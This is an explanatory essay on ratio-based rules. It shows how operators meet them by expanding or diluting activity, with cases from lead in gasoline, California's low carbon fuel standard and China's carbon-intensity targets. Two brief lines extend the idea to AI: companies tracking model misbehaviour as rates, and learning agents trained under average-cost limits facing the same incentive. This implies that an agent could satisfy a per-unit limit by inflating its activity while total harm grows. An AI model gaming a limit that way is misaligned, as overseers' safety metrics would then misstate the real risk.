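# Safety rules set as ratios, and how they can be met by doing more of the risky activity

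## How a ratio rule can be met by doing more

A ratio rule limits one quantity relative to another, such as grams of pollutant per mile driven, accidents per flight or patients per nurse. An absolute cap limits the total over a stated period, regardless of the amount of activity. Regulators write ratio rules for factories, vehicles and nursing homes, and AI companies use the same form when they track how often their models misbehave. A ratio rule limits the harm per unit of activity but not the number of units. Under some conditions, the cheapest way to comply is to add more units, which increases total harm even though the operator is obeying the rule.

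Much of environmental law sets limits as ratios. *The General Equilibrium Incidence of Environmental Mandates* (Fullerton and Heutel, 2007) cites a 1982 survey in which 70 percent of US air pollution agencies and half of the water agencies reported limits on emissions per unit of output. Nearly all of them reported limits per unit of some input, such as fuel. A new sulfuric acid plant, for example, may emit up to 2 kilograms of sulfur dioxide per metric ton of acid. Regulators use ratios because nobody expects a large plant to emit as little as a small one, and because with a ratio they don't have to decide how many tons each firm may release.

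Governments face the same choice when they put a price on carbon. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies, which cover just over 29 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The European Union's trading system has an absolute cap, while China's links the cap to firms' output, as *Modelling and Calibration of Climate-Related Credit Risk Under the Emissions Trading System* (2026) notes. Many governments, including India's, have chosen a benchmark per unit of production, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Carbon pricing revenues at 107 billion in 2025*.

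### A company with a fixed hazard

A hypothetical repair company has a fuel depot that is expected to cause 10 incidents a year, however much work the company does. Each job adds another 0.01 expected incidents, and the rule allows 0.02 per job. At 500 jobs a year, the company expects 15 incidents, or 0.03 per job, and fails. At 1,000 jobs, it expects 20 incidents, or 0.02 per job, and passes. It now meets the rule with five more expected incidents a year, although neither the depot nor each job is any safer.

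The number of jobs is the company's exposure, meaning the amount of activity that can cause harm. Here it is also the denominator, the quantity the rule divides by. The two often coincide but need not: a limit on pollutant per liter of wastewater has water as its denominator, while the exposure is the factory's production. Total risk is the expected harm over a stated period, summed over all units of activity. When the rate is harm per unit of exposure,

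total risk = rate × exposure

A ratio rule limits only the first factor. To see how much activity the company needs in order to pass, write F for the fixed hazard, v for the hazard each job adds, r for the limit and x for the number of jobs. The company complies when (F + vx)/x ≤ r. Multiplying by x and collecting terms gives F ≤ (r − v)x, so if r is larger than v,

x ≥ F/(r − v)

With the numbers above, x ≥ 10/(0.02 − 0.01) = 1,000. Each job brings an allowance of 0.02 and uses 0.01 of it. The remaining 0.01 goes toward covering the depot's hazard of 10, so it takes 1,000 jobs to cover it all. If r is less than or equal to v, no number of jobs is enough.

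Tightening the limit increases the expected number of incidents if the company responds only by growing. At a limit of 0.015, it needs 2,000 jobs to pass and expects 30 incidents. At 0.011, it needs 10,000 jobs and expects 110. In general, a company that just meets a limit of r expects rF/(r − v) incidents, which grows without bound as r falls toward v.

An absolute cap on incidents limits how much work the company can do. If the regulator allows 15 incidents a year in total, the company must keep 10 + 0.01x at or below 15, so it can do at most 500 jobs, whereas the ratio rule requires at least 1,000.

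### Lower risk, dilution and scaling

Instead of growing, the company could lower the risk of each unit, which is presumably what the regulator wanted. Moving half the fuel off site would cut the fixed hazard to 5, so 500 jobs would bring 10 incidents, or 0.02 per job.

The company could also use dilution, adding low-risk units to lower the average while the harmful units remain. The expansion to 1,000 jobs was dilution because every new job was safer than the old average. In the extreme case, the added units carry no risk. If the company logged 250 harmless office visits as jobs, its rate would fall to 15/750, again 0.02, but the number of incidents would not change.

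Scaling means expanding the risky activity and its safeguards in proportion. A company that passes with one depot and 1,000 jobs can open a second depot with its own crew and 1,000 jobs and still pass, even though it has twice as many incidents. Similarly, under a staffing limit of 20 machines per supervisor, a firm with 100 machines and five supervisors can grow to 200 machines and ten supervisors without changing its ratio.

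| What the company does | Jobs | Expected incidents | Incidents per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 15 | 0.03 |
| Halves the fixed hazard | 500 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Adds 250 harmless jobs (dilution) | 750 | 15 | 0.02 |
| Adds 500 ordinary jobs (dilution) | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Opens a second depot with 1,000 more jobs (scaling) | 2,000 | 40 | 0.02 |

Refiners could meet an early US limit on lead in gasoline by dilution. They had added lead since the 1920s to raise the fuel's octane. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first limited the average lead content of all the gasoline a refinery produced, leaded and unleaded together. Under a limit of half a gram per gallon, a refiner making 100 gallons of each kind could put one gram in every leaded gallon. If it made another 100 gallons of unleaded, it could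 put in a gram and a half. The EPA knew this, and wanted more unleaded gasoline on the market. Total lead use fell anyway, because drivers were replacing old cars with models that needed unleaded fuel.

In 1982 the agency changed the denominator to leaded gallons only and set the limit at 1.1 grams of lead per gallon. It expected a 34 percent greater reduction in lead use from the new standard, according to EPA (1985). But it also let refineries that used less lead than the limit earn credits and sell them to refineries that used more. Large service stations then began to mix alcohol into leaded gasoline, which lowered the lead in each gallon without removing any lead, and sold the resulting credits. About 300 of these blenders were reporting trades by early 1985 and twice as many a year later, compared with some 250 traditional refineries. Newell and Rogers think blending was probably also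 a cheap way to reduce lead content, but it overwhelmed the agency's reporting system.

If a rule limits the amount of pollutant per unit of water, a factory can comply by adding water. *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control* (Helfand, 1988) mentions that EPA staff worried that such a limit might only increase the use of the diluting input, without reducing pollution. The federal rules for factories that discharge into public sewers, published in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), now forbid dilution as a substitute for treatment and let the authority limit the mass of pollutant where it finds a factory diluting. The authority may also convert a limit per unit of production into a daily mass limit by multiplying it by the factory's average output. It must base that average on actual long-term production, not design capacity, which a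 factory could easily overstate. If a factory has exchanged a concentration limit for a mass limit, it must report expected production changes of more than 20 percent, and the authority must then recalculate the limit, so the limit can still rise with output over the years.

### The charge and the subsidy

Economists have a compact way to describe the incentive. Take a firm that sells q units at a price p and causes emissions e, which could equally be expected accidents. Its costs C(q, e) rise with output. They also rise as the firm pushes emissions down, because cleaner production costs money. The rule is e ≤ σq, where σ is the permitted emissions per unit. The firm maximizes pq − C(q, e) subject to that rule, and the standard method is to add the constraint to the profit with a multiplier λ:

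L = pq − C(q, e) + λ(σq − e)

The multiplier measures how much profit the firm would gain from permission to emit one unit more. It is zero when the rule does not bind. Setting the derivatives with respect to q and e to zero gives two conditions:

p + λσ = ∂C/∂q

−∂C/∂e = λ

The firm cuts emissions until the last unit of cutting costs λ (the second condition), as it would if it were charged λ for every unit emitted. It expands output until the last unit costs p + λσ to make, which is more than the customer pays (the first condition), as if it received a subsidy of λσ on each unit it sells. When the rule binds, e = σq, so the notional charge λe and the notional subsidy λσq cancel in total, but both still affect the firm's decisions about the next unit. Under an absolute cap e ≤ E, the same steps give the same charge but no subsidy, because the first condition becomes p = ∂C/∂q. Both terms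 also appear in limits on the carbon content of fuel and, with reward in place of profit, in learning agents trained under a limit on average cost.

Credit trading can reveal the hidden prices. Mannix (2018), in *Public Interest Comment on The Environmental Protection Agency's Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, puts the price of lead credits after 1982 at around 2 cents per gram. Since every leaded gallon earned 1.1 grams of allowance, the subsidy came to about 2.2 cents a gallon. The exact figure is doubtful, because Newell and Rogers had only anecdotal evidence on prices, and it suggests less than 1 cent per gram in the first years, which would at least halve the subsidy.

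Fischer's *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues* (2001) models how a ratio rule affects a whole industry. Competitive firms trade credits under a common standard, and the cost of making a unit depends only on how clean it is. If the regulator sets the standard at the emissions rate that would be best for society, firms make each unit exactly as clean as they should. But they sell too many units, because the price includes the cost of cleaner production and not the damage from the remaining emissions. Total emissions are therefore above the efficient level. Fischer proves that, in this model, the industry is larger than it would be under a well-set charge on emissions, but still smaller than it would be with no rule, because cleaner production raises the price and buyers buy less.

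Helfand (1991), in *Standards versus Standards*, compared several kinds of limit on a single firm, each set to achieve the same abatement. In Fullerton and Heutel's summary, a cap on emissions left the firm with the highest profit and a cap on output reduced production the most, while many of the other effects depended on the firm's technology. When abatement was not held equal, a limit per unit of output could increase total emissions. The 1988 paper shows the reasoning for a firm with two inputs, one that pollutes and one that abates. For the same pollution, Helfand's "dilution" standards lead to more output and less profit than an emissions cap. Compared with no regulation, they could raise or lower output.

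The repair company's growth is unambiguous because each extra unit adds fewer incidents than the rule allows. Let m be the emissions added by one more unit of output. That unit earns the firm a notional subsidy of λσ and incurs a notional charge of λm, for a net gain of λ(σ − m). In Fischer's industry every unit is alike and m equals σ once firms comply, so the gain is zero. For the repair company m is 0.01 and σ is 0.02, because most of its incidents come from a depot that does not grow with the business. Fixed hazards produce this pattern, and so does any supply of cheap, harmless units.

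Fischer takes the second possibility to its limit by letting firms with no emissions join the trading scheme at no cost until they make up a share ρ of it. The original polluters may then emit at 1/(1 − ρ) times the standard, which is twice the standard when ρ is one half and ten times when ρ is nine tenths. As ρ approaches 1, credits become worthless and total emissions return to their unregulated level, even though every firm complies. If the regulator instead fixed the total number of permits, the same newcomers would not raise total emissions. Unlimited free entry is an extreme assumption, but the entry of the alcohol blenders was a milder case of it.

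The subsidy can still help where a few firms dominate a market, because such firms tend to produce too little. *An Advantage of Emission Intensity Regulation for Emission Cap Regulation* (Hirose and Matsumura, 2018) compares the two kinds of limit in such a market while holding total emissions equal. Output is higher under the ratio rule, because each extra unit raises the emissions a firm may release, and the government has to set a stricter ratio to compensate. Welfare is also higher under the ratio rule when the emissions target is close to zero or close to business as usual, but between those extremes it can be higher under the cap. Mannix, who designed the lead trading system while at the White House budget office, defends ratio rules for a different reason. A cap makes permits scarce, so consumers pay for the scarcity and interest groups spend heavily to get the permits. Fischer is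 less convinced, at least by the argument about market power, because the size of the subsidy depends on the value of the emissions, not on how far output falls short. The case for a ratio is probably stronger when firms differ greatly in size or technology. A thesis with the same title as Helfand's article, *Standards versus standards*, recommends emissions caps for similar firms and limits per unit of output for very different ones.

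### When expansion does not help

The incentive disappears if the operator cannot change the denominator. For example, a county with a target for road deaths per resident does not choose its population. An operator can also change the denominator by changing what counts toward it. Fischer reports that some producers in the lead program added a little lead to unleaded gasoline so that the gallons would qualify as leaded and earn credits.

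Expansion may also cost more than it saves. Suppose the repair company has customers for only 500 jobs and would lose $40 on each one beyond that. Growing to 1,000 jobs would cost it $20,000 a year. If moving half the fuel off site costs $15,000 a year, the company moves the fuel. If it costs $30,000, the company takes on the unprofitable jobs. The algebra gives the same result, because λ equals the cost of the last unit of emissions cut. When that cost is low, λ is small, and so is the subsidy on growth.

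Fixed demand has a similar effect. If buyers want the same quantity at any price, the subsidy cannot increase output, and in Fischer's model it becomes equivalent to a lump-sum payment. A ratio rule is then equivalent to an absolute cap. For a company that will do 500 jobs regardless, a limit of 0.02 incidents per job is a cap of 10 incidents.

### Rewarding expansion and permitting it

Total risk can rise under a ratio rule either because the rule rewards expansion or because it merely permits it. A rule rewards expansion when adding a unit makes compliance easier, which gives the operator a reason to grow that it would not otherwise have. In the notation above, this happens when the rule binds and σ is larger than m. A rule merely permits expansion when added units bring just enough allowance to cover themselves, or when the operator is so far inside the limit that the rule does not affect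 its plans. The operator then grows for its own reasons. The repair company that goes from 500 jobs to 1,000 in order to pass is responding to a reward. The company that opens a second depot because business is good is merely permitted to grow, since its new jobs bring an allowance of 20 incidents and use all 20.

The gasoline program's pooled average counted leaded and unleaded gasoline together. This rewarded refiners for making unleaded gasoline, since every unleaded gallon let them put more lead in the leaded ones. After 1982 unleaded gallons no longer counted, but the new limit allowed 1.1 grams of lead for each leaded gallon, so total lead use could still rise with sales of leaded fuel. When EPA set that limit, it forecast that refiners would use 21.4 billion grams of lead in 1988. By 1985 it had raised the forecast to 35.7 billion, 67 percent more. EPA attributed the increase to drivers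 putting leaded gasoline into vehicles built for unleaded, and estimated that 16 percent of those vehicles were being misfueled. Refiners could supply all of that extra fuel without breaking the limit.

The distinction affects both what counts as evidence and which remedy is needed. Growth in an activity under a ratio rule does not show that the rule caused it. To show that the rule rewarded growth, one has to know what the operator would have done without the rule, or at least that the added units lowered a ratio that was close to its limit. A regulator can remove the reward by excluding diluting units from the denominator or by setting a separate limit on the fixed hazard. Neither change would stop the company with two depots from opening a third. To prevent that, the regulator would need to limit total risk or exposure itself.

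## A limit on the carbon content of fuel

A low carbon fuel standard limits the average greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy in the fuel that companies supply for a region's vehicles. A company can comply by selling less gasoline or by selling more of a cleaner fuel such as ethanol. Because ethanol also causes emissions, selling more of it can raise total emissions. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger ordered a standard for California in January 2007. In July 2026 Hawaii became the fifth US state with one, according to Biomass Magazine's *Hawaii governor signs clean fuel standard into law*.

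### Credits and deficits in California

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's climate regulator, gives each fuel a carbon intensity score in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of energy. The score covers the fuel's whole life cycle, which for ethanol runs from the cornfield to the exhaust pipe. CARB sets a target score for each year, but the system doesn't limit total emissions. *California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard*, a report from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, describes the trading system. Fuel above the target incurs deficits and fuel below it earns credits, each worth one metric ton. Companies with deficits buy credits from companies with a surplus, and anyone can save credits for later years.

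In 2024 gasoline had a score of 100.45 and the target was 87.01, so a seller needed credits for only 13.44 of the 100.45 grams. Credits cost an average of $64 a ton that year, according to CARB's *Monthly LCFS Credit Transfer Activity* (2026). Spread over all the carbon in gasoline, the cost was about $8.60 a ton. A driver deciding whether to take a trip therefore faces a weak carbon price, while a company choosing between gasoline and a cleaner fuel faces the full $64 a ton on the difference between the two fuels' scores.

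Stricter targets took effect on July 1, 2025. The state office that reviews regulations had rejected an earlier version as unclear that February (Bledsoe, Carmeli and Yeager, 2025, *California Low Carbon Fuel Standard Amendments Take Effect*). The change required an immediate 9 percent cut in carbon intensity (Argus Media, 2025), and CARB now aims for cuts of 30 percent by 2030 and 90 percent by 2045 (CARB, 2025). An environmental group's 2024 lawsuit against the amendments was still in the courts in July 2026 (Argus Media, 2026, *Court challenge hangs over CARB market updates*).

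Companies have had little trouble complying so far. All 88 with deficits met their 2025 obligations, and the market ended the year with 39.7 million unused credits (CARB, 2026). The surplus began to shrink in the first quarter of 2026, when new deficits exceeded new credits by more than 30 percent, according to OPIS's *California LCFS Cumulative Credit Bank Reduced by 8.46% in Q1 2026* (2026).

The amendments also include a mechanism that tightens the targets ahead of schedule when unused credits accumulate. According to CARB's *Automatic Acceleration Mechanism (AAM) Implementation Schedule* (2026), the stock of unused credits must exceed three times the average quarterly deficits, and companies must have generated more credits than deficits over the previous four quarters. CARB will first announce whether both conditions have been met in May 2027. Neither condition refers to total emissions,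 so a large increase in the fuel Californians burn would not by itself trigger the mechanism.

### How 100 units of fuel become 120

Suppose a company sells 100 units of gasoline with 100 units of carbon in each, or 10,000 in total. A new standard limits the average to 90 units of carbon per unit of fuel. Ethanol has 80, so each unit of ethanol is 10 below the limit and offsets one unit of gasoline, which is 10 above it. Any mix with at least as much ethanol as gasoline complies.

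| What the company sells | Gasoline | Ethanol | Average carbon | Total carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the standard | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| The same amount of energy | 50 | 50 | 90 | 9,000 |
| 20 percent more energy | 60 | 60 | 90 | 10,800 |
| All the old gasoline, plus ethanol | 100 | 100 | 90 | 18,000 |

If the company keeps its energy sales at 100 units, total carbon falls by a tenth. If it sells 60 units of each fuel, cutting gasoline removes 4,000 units of carbon but the ethanol adds 4,800, so the total rises from 10,000 to 10,800. Because total carbon at the limit is 90 times the energy sold, a 10 percent cut in the average lowers the total unless energy sales grow by more than about 11 percent. Whether they do depends on how sellers and drivers respond to the standard.

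### Which fuel responds more

Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009), in *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?*, model a competitive industry that makes two fuels, a dirtier and a cleaner one. With quantities q₁ and q₂ and carbon contents m₁ and m₂, the standard is

(m₁q₁ + m₂q₂)/(q₁ + q₂) ≤ σ

As in the repair company's case, each unit brings a charge on emissions and a subsidy on output, which add up to a net charge of λ(m − σ), where λ is now the price of a credit. The net charge is a tax on gasoline, so companies make less of it, and a subsidy for ethanol, so they make more of it than they would at the same price without the standard. In the example above, the tax and the subsidy are both 10λ per unit.

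A tax on carbon would charge gasoline at 100 times the tax rate and ethanol at 80 times. Holland and colleagues prove that when the cleaner fuel emits any carbon, the standard can produce the best outcome for society only if demand for energy is completely fixed. In some cases the best standard is one too loose to have any effect.

Total emissions rise if the subsidy adds more carbon through ethanol than the tax removes through gasoline. This is more likely when gasoline output barely responds to price and ethanol output responds strongly. Holland and colleagues give a numerical example in which each unit of gasoline contains 1 unit of carbon, each unit of ethanol contains 0.75, and the standard is halfway between, at 0.875. When the cost of gasoline climbs steeply with output, companies cut gasoline only from 24.2 to 18.75 units but raise ethanol from 8.4 to 18.75. Emissions rise about 8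 percent, from 30.47 to 32.81. When the cost of gasoline climbs a quarter as steeply, companies cut gasoline from 90.4 units to 35.3, and emissions fall by about a third.

A lax standard is also more likely to raise emissions. In another of their examples, the costs of both fuels rise at the same rate. A standard of 0.9 raises emissions from 52.73 to 53.68, while a standard of 0.875 lowers them to 47.73. At 0.875 the subsidy on ethanol and the tax on gasoline are equal, but at 0.9 the subsidy is 0.15λ and the tax only 0.10λ, because the standard is closer to gasoline's carbon content.

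A tighter limit led to more incidents at the repair company because the company could not shrink its fuel depot. A fuel company that could not sell less gasoline would have the same problem. If it sold 100 units of gasoline, it would need to sell 100 units of ethanol to meet a limit of 90, and 300 to meet a limit of 85. Tightening the limit works in Holland and colleagues' examples because companies can sell less of the harmful product.

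### A simulated national standard

Holland and colleagues simulated a national standard in the US gasoline market of 2005 to see which outcome was likely. That year, Americans bought 117 billion gallons at an average price of $2.27 a gallon. Ethanol supplied about 2 percent of the energy and, in the main scenarios, emitted about three quarters as much carbon as gasoline. The researchers used seven sets of assumptions about supply, demand and the carbon content of ethanol, and for each set they tested standards that cut the average carbon content of fuel by 1, 5 and 10 percent.

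Emissions fell in 20 of the 21 cases. They rose by 0.1 percent in the other case, which combined the mildest standard with the most responsive ethanol supply and the least responsive gasoline supply. The 10 percent standard cut emissions by between 11 and 45 percent, usually by more than it cut the average, because fuel became more expensive and drivers bought less of it. Total emissions can therefore rise under such a standard, but they usually fall.

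The reductions were expensive. Holland and colleagues measured cost as the combined loss to consumers and producers. Depending on how responsive the markets were, the 10 percent standard cost $307 to $2,272 per ton of emissions avoided, or $80 billion to $760 billion a year. An efficient policy would have achieved the same reductions for $60 to $868 a ton. Even with a hypothetical cheap ethanol that emits a fifth as much carbon as gasoline, the standard cost $161 a ton, compared with $49 for the efficient policy.

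The highest costs probably have little bearing on any standard that a government would keep. They assume that fuel reaches $14.94 a gallon. Most of the scenarios also require ethanol to grow from 2 percent of the fuel supply to around 40 percent, when most cars could not run on such a blend. The gap between the two policies is more informative, since both are estimated under the same assumptions. It arises mainly because the standard leaves people using too much fuel. Driving less is one of the surest ways to cut emissions, but it doesn't lower the average carbon content of fuel.

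Drivers may still prefer the standard. In the most responsive market, the 10 percent standard raised the fuel price to $2.87 a gallon, while the efficient policy raised it to $3.52. Consumers lost about $66 billion a year under the standard and $130 billion under the efficient policy, which helps explain why politicians like standards.

### Changing the denominator

The efficient policy in the simulation is a fuel standard with a different denominator. It divides a company's current emissions by the energy it sold in some past year. The company in the example sold 100 units before the standard, so a limit of 90 caps its total emissions at 9,000. If it sells 60 units of each fuel, its ratio is 10,800/100, or 108, and it fails the standard. Selling more ethanol no longer raises the amount it may emit.

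Choosing the year is difficult because each company will argue for the one in which it sold the most. A rolling average of the last five years avoids the argument but restores part of the subsidy, because every unit sold today raises the allowance in later years. Holland and colleagues also show that a tax on all fuel could be added to the ordinary standard. If the tax equals the damage per ton multiplied by σ, and the credit price equals the damage per ton, the tax cancels the subsidy exactly.

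Regulators can also count saved energy in the denominator. *Energy efficiency and emissions intensity standards* (Fell, Kaffine and Steinberg, 2015) studies this option for power plants, where a utility might earn credit for helping customers replace their light bulbs. Crediting the savings at the right rate makes the standard as efficient as an emissions tax if people want a fixed amount of light and heat, but not if they use more when light and heat get cheaper, because the standard then subsidizes everything that electricity provides.

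### When a ratio can be better than a cap

A ratio has an advantage over a cap when nobody knows how much fuel people will want. Suppose the company's customers want 120 units of energy in a boom year. Without any rule, they would burn 120 units of gasoline, containing 12,000 units of carbon. Under the ratio rule, they use 60 units of each fuel, containing 10,800. The company sells the same fuel as in the earlier example, where the rule raised emissions, but here the rule lowers them by 1,200 because demand would have grown anyway. A cap of 9,000 would allow only 75 units of carbon per unit of energy, which is less than ethanol contains, so the company could not meet this demand with these two fuels.

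The economic argument is that an extra ton of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whether that year's emissions are slightly high or slightly low, so companies should ideally face the same carbon price in booms and slumps. Under a fixed cap, the price rises in a boom and falls in a slump, while a limit that loosens with output can steady it. Depending on how uncertain demand is, this benefit can outweigh the waste from subsidizing output. Holland and colleagues mention a Californian market in pollution permits that nearly collapsed during the state's electricity crisis, when critics blamed its rigid limits for high power prices.

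A regulator can get much of this flexibility without rewarding each company for its own growth. Holland and colleagues consider one design that ties a company's allowance to a fixed share of what all the other companies sell. The allowance then rises in a boom, but the company can't increase it by selling more.

The second argument for a ratio is that some producers are outside the regulator's reach. If a cap or an emissions tax makes regulated fuel expensive, customers may buy from those producers instead. Suppose the company in the boom year meets the cap of 9,000 by selling 50 units of each fuel, and its customers buy the missing 20 units of gasoline across the state line. Total carbon is then 11,000, 200 more than under the ratio rule. The ratio rule's subsidy keeps the regulated company's price down, so it loses fewer customers. Fell and colleagues cite a 2012 paper in which Holland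 finds that, for this reason, a ratio can do better than an emissions tax. The argument depends on how easily customers can switch, and it is weak where the regulator also covers imports, as California does for fuel.

### What the standard did in California

Huseynov and Palma (2018), in *Does California's Low Carbon Fuel Standards reduce carbon dioxide emissions?*, estimated that the standard cut carbon dioxide from the state's transportation sector by around 10 percent. Three statistical methods gave similar results, including synthetic control, which compares California with a weighted mix of other places. Huseynov and Palma (2019), in *Correction*, replaced incorrect figures in the paper.

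The estimate is evidence that emissions did not rise within the state, but it does not show what happened to total emissions. Estimates from such comparisons can include the effects of other policies that California adopted in the same years. This one also covers only California's transportation sector, so it leaves out emissions from growing crops and refining fuel elsewhere. CARB's figure, 320 million tons of carbon dioxide displaced since 2011, depends on the life cycle scores and on what would have happened to the cleaner fuel without the standard.

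Both assumptions are open to doubt. About 80 percent of credits have gone to biofuels, and the fastest-growing of these is renewable diesel, much of it made from soybean and canola oil. When farmers grow crops for fuel, others may clear forest to grow food, and the Kleinman Center warns that the scores may understate the resulting emissions. If the ethanol in the earlier example contained 100 units of carbon instead of 80, the company selling 50 units of each fuel would report 9,000 units of carbon but emit 10,000. If it sold 60 units of each, it would emit 12,000 and still comply.

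Companies can also redirect fuel that already exists. Federal law requires fuel suppliers to use biofuels somewhere in the United States, and in 2022 Californians used about half of the country's renewable diesel. A truckload that goes to California instead of Texas lowers California's average without changing the national total. Breakthrough Journal's *Paying Extra for Biofuels, Twice* (2026) criticizes the standard for subsidizing fuel that the federal mandate already requires, and puts the cost to drivers at 17 cents a gallon in January 2026. The Kleinman Center's later article, *Tracking Gasoline Price Impacts in California*, concludes that the subsidized biofuels cut emissions little, if at all. This conclusion is much less favorable than Huseynov and Palma's estimate, partly because the article includes emissions outside California.

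Methane captured from dairy manure is an extreme case of dilution. CARB gives some of this fuel a negative score, reasoning that the methane would otherwise have escaped into the air. In the example, one unit of fuel with a score of −300 would be 390 below the limit and would cover 39 units of gasoline. In the first nine months of 2023, methane captured from dairies and other sources supplied about 1 percent of California's transportation fuel and earned 17 percent of the credits. The Kleinman Center reports that at high credit prices, the subsidies may have made it profitable to keep larger herds for their manure.

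A separate cap on emissions does not necessarily limit these effects. Scott (2023) simulated California's fuel standard together with the state's emissions cap and found that the two could lead to higher emissions than the cap alone. The standard encouraged companies to make more alternative fuel, and some of the emissions from making it fell outside the cap.

None of this work shows that Californians burned enough extra fuel to raise total emissions, as in the example with 120 units. The better-documented problems are inaccurate scores and fuel that would have replaced petroleum anyway.

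The amendments published by CARB (2025) respond to the concern about crops with another ratio rule. Diesel from soybean, canola and sunflower oil can earn credits only up to 20 percent of a company's total biomass-based diesel. A company that sells 80 million gallons made from used cooking oil can earn credits on 20 million gallons made from soybeans. If it sells twice as much diesel from used cooking oil, it can earn credits on twice as much from soybeans. Crop-based diesel above the limit earns no credits, but it generally incurs no deficits either, so it remains more attractive than petroleum diesel. Fuel from palm oil can't earn any credits.

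Suppliers must also document where their crops come from, and certification is required from 2028, according to CARB's *2025 LCFS Amendment Implementation FAQ* (2025). Martin's *New Guidance Supports Soy Fuel Growth* (2026) reports that they don't have to trace soybeans to individual fields. The 20 percent limit doesn't start until January 2028 for companies that already had an approved biomass-based diesel or had applied for approval under the previous rules.

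## China's move from carbon intensity to absolute limits

A country can also set a ratio rule for itself. Since 2009, China's main climate target has been a limit on carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of gross domestic product (GDP). In 2025 China announced an absolute target for 2035, but its main binding climate target for 2030 is still a ratio.

### The first pledge

At the time of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, China pledged to cut its emissions intensity by 40 to 45 percent between 2005 and 2020. It later reported a cut of 48.4 percent, according to Dialogue Earth's *Will China fulfil its key climate pledge?* The economy more than tripled over the same 15 years. China therefore beat its target while its total emissions rose by more than half, since 3 × 0.516 is about 1.55. Most of the increase came before 2015. Emissions were stable from 2015 to 2019 because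 intensity fell by about 6 percent a year.

In general, if intensity falls by a share c and GDP grows by a share g, emissions are multiplied by

(1 − c)(1 + g)

If carbon intensity falls by 18 percent while GDP grows by 30 percent, emissions rise by 6.6 percent, because 0.82 × 1.30 = 1.066. Emissions fall only if the proportional cut in intensity is larger than g/(1 + g), where g is GDP growth. For 30 percent growth, that means a cut of more than about 23 percent.

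### The 2021–2025 target and the change in accounting

Those were roughly China's actual numbers for 2021 to 2025. The government's five-year plan had a target of 18 percent, and GDP grew by about 30 percent. China could therefore have met the target with 6.6 percent more emissions, but it fell short. Dialogue Earth lists annual cuts in intensity of 3.8, 0.8, 0 and 3.4 percent for the first four years, and the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gives 5.0 percent for the fifth. Together they make

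0.962 × 0.992 × 1.000 × 0.966 × 0.950 = 0.876

or a cut of 12.4 percent. With 30 percent growth, that implies a 14 percent rise in emissions.

In March 2026 the government instead reported a cut of 17.7 percent (Patel 2026, *Q&A*), after changing which emissions count. The old measure covered all fossil fuels, including those that chemical companies use as raw material, according to *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* (Myllyvirta 2026). The new one appears to leave out the raw material and add emissions from industrial processes, such as the carbon dioxide that limestone gives off in cement making. Both changes improved the result, because the chemical industry had grown quickly while cement output had fallen by 30 percent during a property slump.

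The new figure implies that emissions rose by only 7 percent, since 0.823 × 1.30 = 1.07. The difference is about 730 million tons a year, as much as Germany emits. Myllyvirta, the lead analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), could attribute only about half of it to the change in scope. The government has not published its method.

Three specialists from the Institute for Global Decarbonization Progress defend the change in Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*. They estimate that intensity fell by 13 to 15 percent on the old measure, but argue that the new one puts cement and steel makers' process emissions under a binding target for the first time and prepares the way for an absolute cap. They also say that China's international pledge, to cut intensity by more than 65 percent between 2005 and 2030, depends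 on its national emissions inventory, not the annual statistics. Myllyvirta suspects gaps in the inventory too. From 2018 to 2021, the chemical industry's reported process emissions rose by 13 percent, while the use of fossil fuels as raw material rose by 29 percent.

Counting process emissions is reasonable for future targets, but setting a target under one definition and judging it under another is harder to justify. Even so, China missed the 18 percent target by all these estimates, including its own.

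Statisticians can also change the result by revising GDP, as they do after economic censuses. Suppose GDP has grown by 30 percent and emissions by 6.6 percent, so intensity has fallen by 18 percent. If a census then leads them to raise the final year's GDP by 2 percent, the cut becomes 19.6 percent (1.066/1.326 = 0.804), even though emissions are unchanged. If they also raise the first year's GDP by 2 percent, the two revisions cancel. Revising GDP doesn't affect whether a country meets an absolute cap, but changing which emissions count still does.

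### When growth makes the target easier

Faster growth always raises the emissions that an intensity target allows, but whether it makes the target easier to meet depends on which activities grow. Suppose an economy with a GDP of 100 and emissions of 100 has to cut its intensity by 17 percent, and grows only in services, which emit 0.3 units per unit of GDP. If it grows by 20 percent, its intensity is 106/120, or 0.88, and it misses the target. If it grows by 35 percent, its intensity is 110.5/135, or 0.82, and it meets the target with higher emissions. This is dilution, as in the repair company's case. The economy has to grow by at least 17/(0.83 − 0.3), or about 32 percent, to meet the target.

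Growth in steel or chemicals can raise carbon intensity, because these industries emit more carbon per unit of GDP than the average. China came closer to this pattern after 2020, when its pandemic stimulus favored manufacturing, including steelmaking. According to Dialogue Earth, average GDP growth slowed from 6.7 percent a year in the five years before 2020 to 4.7 percent in 2020–2024, but emissions, which had been stable, began to grow by 2.4 percent a year.

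### The plan for 2030 and the pledge for 2035

The plan for 2026 to 2030 requires a 17 percent cut in intensity. If China achieves exactly that, its emissions will depend on growth:

| GDP growth per year | GDP in 2030 (2025 = 100) | Emissions in 2030 (2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 115.9 | 96.2 |
| 4 percent | 121.7 | 101.0 |
| 5 percent | 127.6 | 105.9 |
| 6 percent | 133.8 | 111.1 |

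Emissions can rise if the economy grows by more than 3.8 percent a year. Myllyvirta and Schäpe, in *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, expect annual growth of 4.5 to 5 percent, which would allow emissions to rise by 3 to 6 percent over the five years. They calculate that without the change in accounting, China would have had to cut emissions by 2 percent to stay on course for its international pledge. Patel reports that this cut would have required a target of reducing carbon intensity by 23 percent.

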